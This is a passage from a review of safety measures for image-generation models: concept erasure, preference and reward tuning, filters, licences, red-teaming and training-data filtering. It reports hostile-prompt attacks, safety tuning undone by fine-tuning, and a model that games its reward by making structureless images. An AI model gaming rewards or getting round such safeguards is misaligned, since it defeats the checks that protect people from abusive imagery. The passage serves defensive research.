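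On ordinary prompts, the method removed all three concepts the team tried. Van Gogh's style fell from 76% of images to none, Taylor Swift's face from 100% to none, and nudity from 35.6% to none. Erasing Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes on one high-end processor. In the nudity test, the model sometimes produced a blurred patch where clothing should have been, and this was scored as a success.

The method also needs pictures of what it erases (1,000 pairs for Van Gogh, 50 for Taylor Swift and 109 for nudity), while ESD and UCE need only the concept's name. A developer could not lawfully assemble such pairs for child sexual abuse material, so the method could not be used to erase it.

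Xiang and colleagues ran the older methods through the same nudity test, but replaced NudeNet with a model that judges whether an image shows recognisable explicit nudity, because NudeNet kept flagging images that showed none.

| Model | Images with explicit nudity, ordinary prompts | FID on harmless prompts (lower is better) | CLIP score on harmless prompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
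| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 35.6% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2.5% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| UCE | 0% | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| MACE | 0% | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| SalUn | 0% | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

Four of the five methods reach zero, and the fifth comes close. This is good evidence that an edit that takes little compute can stop a model from producing an unwanted concept in normal use. But because the scores are so similar, results on ordinary prompts do little to show which edit is best. UCE, a calculation from 2023 that takes less than a minute, does about as well here as a method published three years later. Xiang and colleagues want something stronger because of how the older edits behave when someone tries to recover the concept.

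## The case for training models to prefer safe images

A developer has to name a concept to erase it, but some harms have no single name. A knife can be harmless in a picture of a kitchen and threatening in a scene of harassment, depending on how the parts of the picture fit together. Preference and reward optimization works from whole images instead. The developer shows the model pairs in which one image is better than the other, or scores images the model has made, and training makes the better ones more likely.

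Companies already train language models to prefer safe outputs, and supporters argue that image models need the same training. Judging whole images can cover any harm the judge can recognise, whatever the prompt. The same score can also reward image quality and fit to the prompt, so developers can train for safety and usefulness together instead of restoring usefulness afterwards. Supporters also expect the approach to handle long lists of harms. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the concept-removal methods ESD-u and UCE were used to remove 723 harmful concepts at once, both models collapsed.

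### Learning from pairs

The older way to train language models on human preferences is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to diffusion models.

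DPO starts from an assumption about how people choose. If r(x) is the quality of image x, the probability that someone prefers x⁺ to x⁻ is

sigmoid(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Equal quality gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The ideal model would earn a high average reward without moving too far from the original, with a number β setting the penalty for moving. If P*(x) is the original model's probability of making x, that ideal model is

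P(x) = P*(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(P(x)/P*(x)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains involves only the tuned model and the original, and training can therefore fit people's choices directly.

A diffusion model cannot easily calculate P(x), because many denoising paths lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues replaced it with the error in the noise prediction. For each image they add known noise ε and compare the tuned network ε̂ with the frozen original ε*:

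Δ = ‖ε − ε̂(z, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε*(z, c)‖²

A negative Δ means that the tuned network has become better than the original at restoring this image. The loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(−β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

At the start the two networks are identical, so both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the error has fallen by 0.001 on the safe image and risen by 0.002 on the unsafe one. With β = 500, the sigmoid's input is 1.5 and the loss drops to 0.20. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on the weights.

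The frozen original model, called the reference model, provides a baseline for each image. Some images are harder to denoise than others, and without the baseline the loss would treat a difficult image as an unlikely one. The reference model also limits how far the tuned model drifts from the original.

That limit is weaker than it looks because the loss depends only on the difference between the two Δs. If the error rises by 0.002 on the safe image and by 0.005 on the unsafe one, the loss is still 0.20, even though the model has got worse on both.

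Wallace and colleagues wanted to make pictures more attractive, not safer. They trained Stable Diffusion XL (a larger successor to the early models) on 851,293 pairs of pictures that users of a web application had ranked. On one set of prompts, people preferred the tuned version to the untuned one 70% of the time. To use the method for safety, researchers had to find suitable pairs.

### Direct Unlearning Optimization

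Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) described the first attempt, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. They argued that the model should unlearn unsafe visual features, because edits tied to prompts miss synonyms. But unsafe pictures also contain harmless things, so a model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest might also lose the ability to generate women and forests.

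A matching safe picture removes that ambiguity. DUO generates an unsafe image, adds noise until little more than the layout is left, and then denoises it while steering away from nudity. The result is much the same scene, but with the people clothed. Park and colleagues made 256 such pairs for nudity and found that using more than 64 brought little benefit. They did not change the cross-attention layers, which are the only ones UCE edits, so that the change would depend less on the wording of a prompt.

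The standard loss damaged ordinary pictures too much, as expected from its formula. DUO therefore adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs of the tuned and original networks when the input is pure noise. At low values of β, ordinary pictures were unrecognisable without this penalty and plausible with it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO blocked nudity in nearly 90% of hostile attempts across the main tests. It kept ordinary pictures about as close to the original model's as the best of the three erasure methods it was compared with (ESD, UCE and SPM), and FID hardly changed, from 13.52 to 13.59. Two of the main tests reused prompts that other researchers had found earlier, so the prompts weren't designed to exploit weaknesses in DUO itself. Another test did use the tuned model's internal values to attack it, and DUO often produced completely corrupted images, which count as successful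 defences.

To handle violence, Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train on each separately and merge the results. DUO still blocked less violence than nudity, and FID worsened to 18.28 at one of the stronger settings. They attribute the difficulty to violence being more abstract. This weakens the broader case somewhat, because preferences are supposed to handle harms without a clear visual boundary better than erasure does.

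### AlignGuard and 723 concepts

AlignGuard, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, applies the idea on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories as I2P. A language model wrote prompts describing unsafe scenes, then rewrote each one to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 of them for training. The image model to be tuned then generated an image from each prompt.

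The training loss has two parts. The first trains the model to prefer the safe image when given the unsafe prompt. The second trains it to prefer the same image when given the safe prompt, which preserves its ability to follow harmless instructions. Without the second part, the share of unsafe prompts that produced a flagged image rose from 7% to 16%, and image quality fell. The researchers also tried teaching the model to "refuse", as language models do, by making a black image the preferred answer. With that method, 21% of unsafe prompts produced a flagged image, and FID rose from 71.0 to 85.4. Using a matching safe scene as the preferred answer seems to work better than using a black image.

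Liu and colleagues got better results by training a separate LoRA add-on for each of seven categories of harm and merging them than by training a single add-on on all the data. To merge them, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through all seven and took each unit from the add-on that responded most strongly to the largest number of prompts. The merged add-on had 4% to 9% of its images flagged, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for the single one. Harms also overlap visually. For example, the "hate" add-on reduced sexual images more than the "sexual" one did.

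The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of results give the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Model | AlignGuard's own test prompts | I2P | Another set of human-written prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
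| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

These large differences extend to prompts that AlignGuard never trained on. But AlignGuard learned from thousands of prompts and images, while the older methods received only the names of the seven categories because they had failed with the full list. The table shows that AlignGuard can use much more information about what to avoid, but not which method is better at removing one well-defined concept.

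The 7% is also close to the false-alarm rate, since harmless captions score 6%. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well safety tuning lasts, replaced Q16 with a newer classifier because of Q16's limited reliability.

Training on more data did not consistently lower the share of images flagged. The share was 10% with a tenth of the training set, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that larger datasets work better, but using half the data gave a worse result than using a tenth.

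The researchers also tested AlignGuard with four automatic methods of finding hostile prompts. Depending on the method, 43% to 67% of the untuned model's images were unsafe, against 21% to 43% for ESD-u and 7% to 12% for AlignGuard. This test compared AlignGuard with no other safety method besides ESD-u.

### Models that draw in a few steps

Many newer models are distilled, which means they have been further trained to finish a picture in about two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual preference loss is poorly suited to these models.

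In an ordinary diffusion model, reducing the error in the predicted noise also reduces the error in the clean picture that the prediction implies. The squared picture error is (σ/α)² times the squared noise error, where α and σ are again the proportions of picture and noise. Some distilled models instead calculate their output by mixing the noisy input back into the prediction, in proportions that change from step to step. Reducing the noise error then doesn't always reduce the picture error, so the loss trains the model on the wrong quantity.

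Their method, CePU, instead calculates error by adding two neighbouring amounts of noise to the same picture, having the model predict the finished picture from each, and measuring how far the predictions disagree. Distilled models need these predictions to agree to work in so few steps. Training increases agreement for the preferred image and reduces it for the other, while a further term keeps harmless output from changing. The whole process takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

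Patel and colleagues compared several methods on six fixed sets of prompts, including hostile ones that none of the methods had trained on. They counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. They also measured how much each method changed harmless pictures, using LPIPS, a score of visual difference where 0 means no change.

| Method | DreamShaper: nudity detections | DreamShaper: change to harmless pictures | SD-Turbo: nudity detections | SD-Turbo: change to harmless pictures |
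|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| UCE | 922 | 0.19 | 533 | 0.08 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.27 | 33 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 260 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.16 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.05 | 98 | 0.08 |
| AlignGuard | 217 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.14 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.08 |

Patel and colleagues' comparison is some of the best evidence for preference training, because all the preference methods learned from the same image pairs and the researchers had no stake in whether DUO beat UCE. On DreamShaper, every preference method left less than half as much nudity as ESD-u or UCE and changed harmless pictures less. FADE, a newer erasure method, reduced nudity further, to 57 detections, but changed harmless pictures by 0.41.

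The results for faces were more mixed. In another version of DreamShaper, a detector recognised one film star in 80% of images before tuning. ESD-x and UCE cut this to zero, AlignGuard to 34% and CePU to 19%. But the detector's recognition rate for other celebrities, which was 69% before tuning, fell to 26% with ESD-x and 18% with UCE, compared with 54% with AlignGuard and 50% with CePU.

Patel and colleagues call preferences ill-defined for plain objects, because an object such as a church has no obvious safe counterpart. For objects, they dropped the preferred image from the loss and trained the model only to move away from the unwanted image.

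### Scoring the model's own images

DUO and AlignGuard train on image pairs made before training begins. As the model changes, it may make unsafe images that look nothing like those in the dataset, and the fixed pairs cannot correct them. Online reward optimization instead scores new images from the current model throughout training, which takes more compute because every update needs fresh samples.

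Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, used a version called group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the model makes a group of images (16 in the main experiments) and a reward function scores them. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

Take four images with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.08, or about 0.283, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to the first image and lowers it for the last. The two in the middle have no effect. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the model nothing. (A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.)

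Dividing by the standard deviation stops prompts with widely varying rewards from dominating training. But it also gives rewards of 0.501, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.499 almost the same advantages as before, so small errors in the reward can have a large influence when the images are nearly equal in quality. Kumar and colleagues limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the earlier model.

Their reward needs no purpose-built safety classifier. It uses a CLIP-style model, already tuned to predict human preferences, that turns both images and text into vectors of length 1. The researchers average the vectors of a few safe phrases, subtract the average for a few unsafe ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safe direction, v. If a is the vector of an image and b that of its prompt, the ordinary reward is their similarity, a · b. A prompt counts as unsafe if b · v is negative, and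 the reward then becomes

a · (b + 0.5v) / ‖b + 0.5v‖

The model still receives the original prompt, but earns the most for an image that matches a safer version of it.

In a two-dimensional example, let v be (1, 0) and let an unsafe prompt have the vector (−0.6, 0.8). A picture that shows exactly what the prompt describes has the same vector, and a tamer version of the scene has (0, 1). The ordinary rewards are 1.00 for the unsafe picture and 0.80 for the tamer one. After the shift they are 0.87 and 0.99, so the tamer picture gets the higher reward. For a more extreme prompt at (−0.8, 0.6), however, the same shift gives both pictures the same reward, 0.89. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but a shift of fixed size could be too small for some prompts there too.

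Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 harmless prompts about combinations of objects. On the I2P benchmark, the share of images flagged by the Q16 classifier fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and nudity detections fell from 646 to 31. In the violence category, the flagged share fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, although none of the unsafe training prompts were about violence. Supporters hope for this kind of generalisation. The share fell less for harassment and illegal activity, to about 25% and 26%.

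The paper's abstract reports 18.07% inappropriate images and 15 nudity detections for the method, but no single model achieved both. The 15 detections came from a variant without safe reference phrases. That variant had 33.4% of its images flagged as inappropriate, slightly worse than ESD-u and UCE in the same table.

The effect on usefulness depends on the measure. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. The harmless training prompts resembled that test, and training with nudity prompts alone gave a score of 44.1%. FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, compared with 40.7 for ESD and 37.4 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse FID to training on generated images rather than photographs, and regard it as a shift in style more than a loss of quality.

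### What the reward misses

Training improves the qualities the judge measures and makes some others worse. When Wallace and colleagues replaced human choices with automatic scores, a model tuned on a score for beauty alone made prettier pictures that matched their prompts less well. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a reward is only a proxy for what people want, and that training can exploit its flaws.

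SafeDiffusion-R1 reports a clear case of this reward gaming. When the reward simply penalised similarity to unsafe prompts, the average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5 because the model had learned to make structureless images that resembled no prompt. The steered reward brought the unsafe score down to 0.002 with an FID of 98.5.

Anyone looking at the pictures would notice that failure. A subtler one could go unnoticed if the classifier used in testing misses the same unsafe content as the reward used in training. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward and Q16 both rely on CLIP-style representations, so part of the improvement on Q16 may come from unsafe content that both fail to detect. The fall in NudeNet detections is better evidence because NudeNet works differently, but NudeNet detects only nudity.

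Some harms are not visible in an image. Whether a nude picture is NCII depends on consent, which no judge can determine from the pixels. DUO, AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 all have the model generate unsafe images during training, so developers who used them against child sexual abuse material would face the same legal obstacle as with VisualErase. They would have to train on lawful substitutes and hope that the effect carried over.

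### Rare images and missing tests

Even with a perfect reward, training would make unsafe images rarer but not impossible. The formula for the ideal model multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r(x)/β), which is never zero. Suppose a prompt gives an unsafe image 40% of the time, the reward is one point higher for safe images than for unsafe ones, and β is 0.2. The odds of an unsafe image fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the probability drops to 0.45%. Someone with a private copy would need about 670 tries for a 95% chance of getting an unsafe image.

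Online training also runs out of unsafe examples as it succeeds. If 1% of the model's images are unsafe, a group of 16 images has a 15% chance of containing at least one to penalize. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%.

Researchers have tested these methods much less than concept erasure. AlignGuard's attack test compared it with one other method and DUO's with three, and each method's developers ran the test themselves. SafeDiffusion-R1's main experiments include no prompts optimised to defeat it and no comparison with DUO. They show that the model remains safe with a different sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, but that is a much easier test.

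The largest gap in the evidence is how well this safety tuning survives later training. Liu and colleagues say that merging their add-on into the weights makes the tuning difficult to reverse, but they do not test this in their main experiments. *SPQR* is designed to measure how well safety holds up under benign fine-tuning, but its survey of methods lists erasure and editing techniques and none trained on preferences or rewards. Published tests of AlignGuard, DUO or SafeDiffusion-R1 after further training are hard to find.

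Later fine-tuning may undo safety training with DPO. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that fine-tuning image models on harmless data can bring back suppressed concepts. The closest evidence on DPO itself comes from a language model tested in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). After DPO training, none of the harmful requests succeeded. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples raised the success rate to 67%, and 5,000 examples raised it only one point further. Language models and diffusion models differ too much for that figure to carry over, but repeating the experiment on an image model would take little compute.

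## The case for tuning as one safeguard among several

Tuning that makes unsafe images rare can still be worth having if another safeguard catches most of the rest. Developers who publish their models' weights make this argument for tuning. They accept that no single safeguard stops every misuse, but argue that filtered training data, tuning, safety filters, licences and takedown requests can together keep misuse from becoming widespread.

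Black Forest Labs sets out this view in detail in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company makes the FLUX image models, and its founders include several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion. It argues that open weights speed up research and let small firms build tools that the original developer would never have thought of. It also concedes that the developer can't oversee private copies or recall them if a weakness turns up after release.

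### The layers around FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs offers some versions of its current model family, announced in *FLUX.2* (2025), only as a hosted service. It has released five others as open weights: [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and four smaller models called [klein], with 4 to 9 billion.

Before training, the company filters out several kinds of nude and pornographic images, along with known abuse material that it identifies with help from the Internet Watch Foundation. After training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. This tuning covers image editing as well as text prompts, which matters because people can make sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph. Most research on erasure and preference training tests only text prompts. *Capable, Open, and Safe* gives no details of the tuning method, so it is hard to say whether the results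 support erasure, preference training or something else.

On its hosted services, the company adds filters and attaches metadata that marks images as AI-generated. It also looks for signs of misuse after release, asks websites and businesses that misuse its models to take the models down, and may ban users. According to NVIDIA's documentation for an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, developers could not remove the CSAM and NCII filters from the hosted version, and the licence for the open version required either filters or manual review. The company also reserved the right to contact known deployers at random to check that they were complying.

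For FLUX.2, a licence of this kind covers [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models. The two 4-billion-parameter [klein] models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require a filter. Black Forest Labs expects the [klein] models to be the ones that most people run on their own machines. For those who run the 4-billion-parameter versions, safety depends more on the tuning.

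Even the stricter licence has limited reach. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call usage terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models, while Black Forest Labs describes its licences as enforceable. Both can be right, because a licence gives the company some leverage over a business that openly runs its model but almost none over a person with a private copy.

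### What Cinder found

Before each of the five open releases, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, try to make the model produce NCII and CSAM. Cinder tested versions of the model saved early, midway and at the end of development, and ran the same evaluation on popular open-weight models from other companies. It used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and some disguised, and some with uploaded images. Human labellers judged the results, which avoids many of the problems with NudeNet and Q16. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and whether the person was still identifiable.

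Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other popular open-weight models. Tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and the [klein] models had the fewest. According to the company, later tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation during deployment could remove nearly all the rest.

The comparison between a model and its own earlier checkpoints is the better evidence about tuning, because differences in training data between companies cannot explain the result. But the reductions range widely, from 77%, which leaves 23 of every 100 successful attacks, to 98%, which leaves two. For the [klein] models, some of the change might also come from distillation, which took place during the same period.

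The tenfold gap between companies reflects everything that differs between their models, including the training data. The test also wasn't identical for every model, since those that could only generate or only edit images faced only one type of attack. Black Forest Labs had used Cinder's earlier rounds to improve its tuning, a chance the other developers didn't have, so some of the gap may come from familiarity with the test.

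The developer commissioned the evaluation and published the results itself, which is a reason for some caution. It also published only relative rates, with each model's score shown as a fraction of the worst model's. This is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell from the chart how often any model fails. Suppose the worst model produced a prohibited image in 60% of attempts. A model with one-tenth that rate would fail 6% of the time, and someone with a private copy would need about 49 tries for a 95% chance of getting a prohibited image. If the worst model's rate were 10%, the better model would fail 1% of the time, and the same chance would take about 299 tries.

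Cinder also could not directly measure what happens when someone fine-tunes the model or adds a LoRA. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this limit but still expects its safeguards to be harder to bypass than those of other models. It reasons that anyone who wants to restore an unsafe ability must supply the expertise, data and computing power. It also expects model-hosting platforms to keep getting better at removing add-ons made for abuse.

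That is plausible but still a prediction. Creţu and colleagues pointed out that an efficient LoRA run typically takes under an hour, and Cinder's results do not show how much longer one would take on FLUX.2. The argument depends more on how many people give up when misuse takes some effort than on stopping a skilled and determined person.

Kamachee and colleagues agree that friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it, and support this with a comparison from 2022. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 as a hosted service, with filtered training data, checks on prompts and images, and account suspensions. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. Stable Diffusion came out a few months later with a licence, a user agreement and a safety filter, but these were not a substantial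 barrier to misuse. The contrast shows that a developer's choices matter, but OpenAI also kept DALL·E 2's weights private, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much tuning can achieve once the weights are public.

### Filters and who controls them

Stable Diffusion's first safety filter checked each finished picture, but users could disable it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the filter in version 1.4 targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore. On a hosted service, the same kind of filter runs on the company's computers, so users can't disable it.

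Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, measured what open models produce without outside filters. They gave harmful prompts to five models and had people judge 1,500 of the images. The raters found harmful content in 47.6% of images for sexual prompts and 89.2% for gore. Third parties had fine-tuned some of the models to bypass content restrictions, so these rates overstate the risk from a typical official release.

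The same researchers tested automatic moderation tools on these images. Most of what the tools flagged was harmful (high precision), but they missed much of the harmful material (low recall). A developer who relies on a filter to catch harmful images that tuning fails to prevent needs high recall above all.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Fingerprint matching cannot detect newly generated child sexual abuse material, so services also need a classifier that works on uncatalogued images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build one. Developers can train it on real abuse material, which is illegal to possess in most cases, or they can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which misses material that doesn't fit those two signals.

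In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a classifier of the first kind, free to organisations it vets, with a model card (a document describing how a model performs and where it is weak). ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST has an interest in the release because its free moderation software includes the classifier.

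The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting hotline, gave OpenAI a way to train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. Filters can therefore learn from real abuse material under controlled conditions, which is one advantage over tuning methods that learn from unsafe images.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right (1/0.52 is 1.9). Companies that tried it early reported results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to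 a ban, and SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

The classifier also works better for some children than for others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Other providers publish no such cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. ROOST adds that the card reports weaker results for the youngest children and no tests on video.

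The card also warns that a classifier's precision can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test set where half the images are abusive, 99.9% of its flags are right. On a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive, it raises about 12 false alarms for every correct flag, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Human reviewers then have to find the false alarms, which is practical for a company with a moderation team, but nobody does that work for a model running on a private computer.

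### Whether the layers add up

If two safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. A filter that misses 10% of unsafe images and a second that misses 20% would together miss 2%. Real safeguards may do worse, because an image that is hard for one to recognise is often hard for the other.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to check this on a hosted service. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited images and let the model generate pictures. An automatic grader decided which pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of the violating pictures its prompt check and its image check would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request first and is trained to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures.

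| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited images missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two filters' combined miss rate is close to the product of their separate miss rates. If they failed independently, they would have let through about 20 of the 685 prohibited images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. They actually let through 27 and 58.

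After filtering, though, thinking mode's advantage almost disappeared. It produced less than a third as many prohibited images as standard mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, so the final rates were nearly the same. If the filters had caught 96.1% of them, as they did in standard mode, about 0.26% of thinking mode's images would have been prohibited ones that got through, rather than 0.84%. A likely explanation is that the model's training prevented the obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, and left the difficult ones. Safer behaviour by the model would add more protection on a private computer, where there may be no filter.

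A newer test shows how much a hosted service can depend on its filters. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), prohibited images got through on 1.09% of hostile prompts with the main model, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. For sexual content, the rate was 0.52%. The model produced a safe image for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the filters blocked 89.1%. The sexual category seems to have been small, since its percentages fit one failure in 193 prompts, a result compatible with a true failure rate as high as 2.5%.

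Tuning can also interfere directly with another safeguard. Leaving out some details, Safe Latent Diffusion works by subtracting a multiple of

ε̂(z, n) − ε̂(z)

from the noise prediction, where n is a list of unsafe words. The difference tells the software which direction to avoid. If tuning has taught the model to ignore those words, the two predictions are nearly equal and there is little left to subtract. The model may still produce the same content from other prompts, so the steering loses its effect while there is still something to steer away from.

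Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this by adding either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE to four models tuned with DUO, the method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe images. SAFREE changes the parts of a prompt's representation that lie close to a list of unsafe words. As a remedy, the researchers used unsafe images to find, for each tuned model, a text vector that still evoked the unwanted concept, and steered away from that vector instead of the word list.

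The table shows the share of 95 hostile nudity prompts that each combination blocked. A lower β means stronger tuning.

| DUO setting | Tuning alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | With Safe Latent Diffusion and the remedy | With SAFREE and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| β = 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| β = 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
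| β = 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

At β = 500, adding SAFREE made the tuned model less safe, though the drop from 92.6% to 84.2% amounts to only eight prompts. "Ineffective" is too strong a word for the results as a whole, because ordinary guidance still helped a good deal where tuning had changed the model least. On 150 violence prompts, SAFREE raised the share blocked from 18.7% to 57.3% for the most weakly tuned model and lowered it from 60.7% to 54.0% for the most strongly tuned one.

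The remedy improved on ordinary guidance at every setting for both nudity and violence, but the pictures differed more from the untuned model's. In the nudity test at β = 500, similarity fell from 0.70 with tuning alone to 0.56 with SAFREE and the remedy, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of that change is desirable, since a safe picture must differ from an unsafe one.

The remedy takes about 15 minutes of computing per model. It needs a set of unsafe images, so for child sexual abuse material it faces the same legal obstacle as VisualErase and DUO. A user with a private copy of the model can also skip the remedy.

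## The case for filtering the training data instead

Tuning and safety filters are both applied to a model that has already learned the unwanted concept. Supporters of data filtering want to remove images of the concept before training starts. A model that never learned the concept can't easily produce it, so users can't get it by writing a clever prompt or switching off a safeguard. Anyone who wants the model to produce it has to find suitable images and train the model on them.

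Erasure researchers accept much of this argument. *TILDE* (2026), which proposes an erasure method, takes a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data as the ideal and treats erasure as an efficient approximation to it. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) also regards a retrained model as the ground truth, although training one was too expensive for the study.

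The argument has especially influenced efforts to prevent AI-generated CSAM. Models can combine concepts they learned separately, so deleting illegal images from the training data is not enough to prevent it. Developers can also try to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same model's training data.

### Support from child-safety groups and companies

Two American non-profits, Thorn (which builds technology to combat child sexual abuse) and All Tech Is Human, have led the push for this separation. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with Stability AI, Hugging Face, Amazon's cloud AI division and several other companies, recommends that developers of open models make their "best efforts" to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It rates the expected impact of doing so as "significant", the higher of its two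 ratings.

According to Thorn (2024), eleven companies committed to the accompanying principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Their shared wording is weaker than the recommendation, because they promise to "address the risk" of having both kinds of image in their training data, which they could do without separating the two. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also lists separating them among the company's commitments.

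Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, reported that it already separated sexual content from images of children in its data. According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), the company's software recognised sexual content with about 95% accuracy but was less accurate at estimating age. Metaphysic gets its data from the studios, and human moderators review every item, which is not feasible for billions of scraped images.

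A year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded that more companies needed to deal with the risk of combination. It also warned that general adult-content filters can miss signs specific to child abuse material. These findings rest partly on the companies' own reports, which Thorn did not verify.

### GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0

Developers had tried filtering before these commitments. The most drastic attempt was OpenAI's GLIDE (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gathered several hundred million images from the internet, removed pictures of people along with some violent images and hate symbols, and used the rest to train a small model for release. They tested this model with hostile prompts and found none that made it draw a recognisable human.

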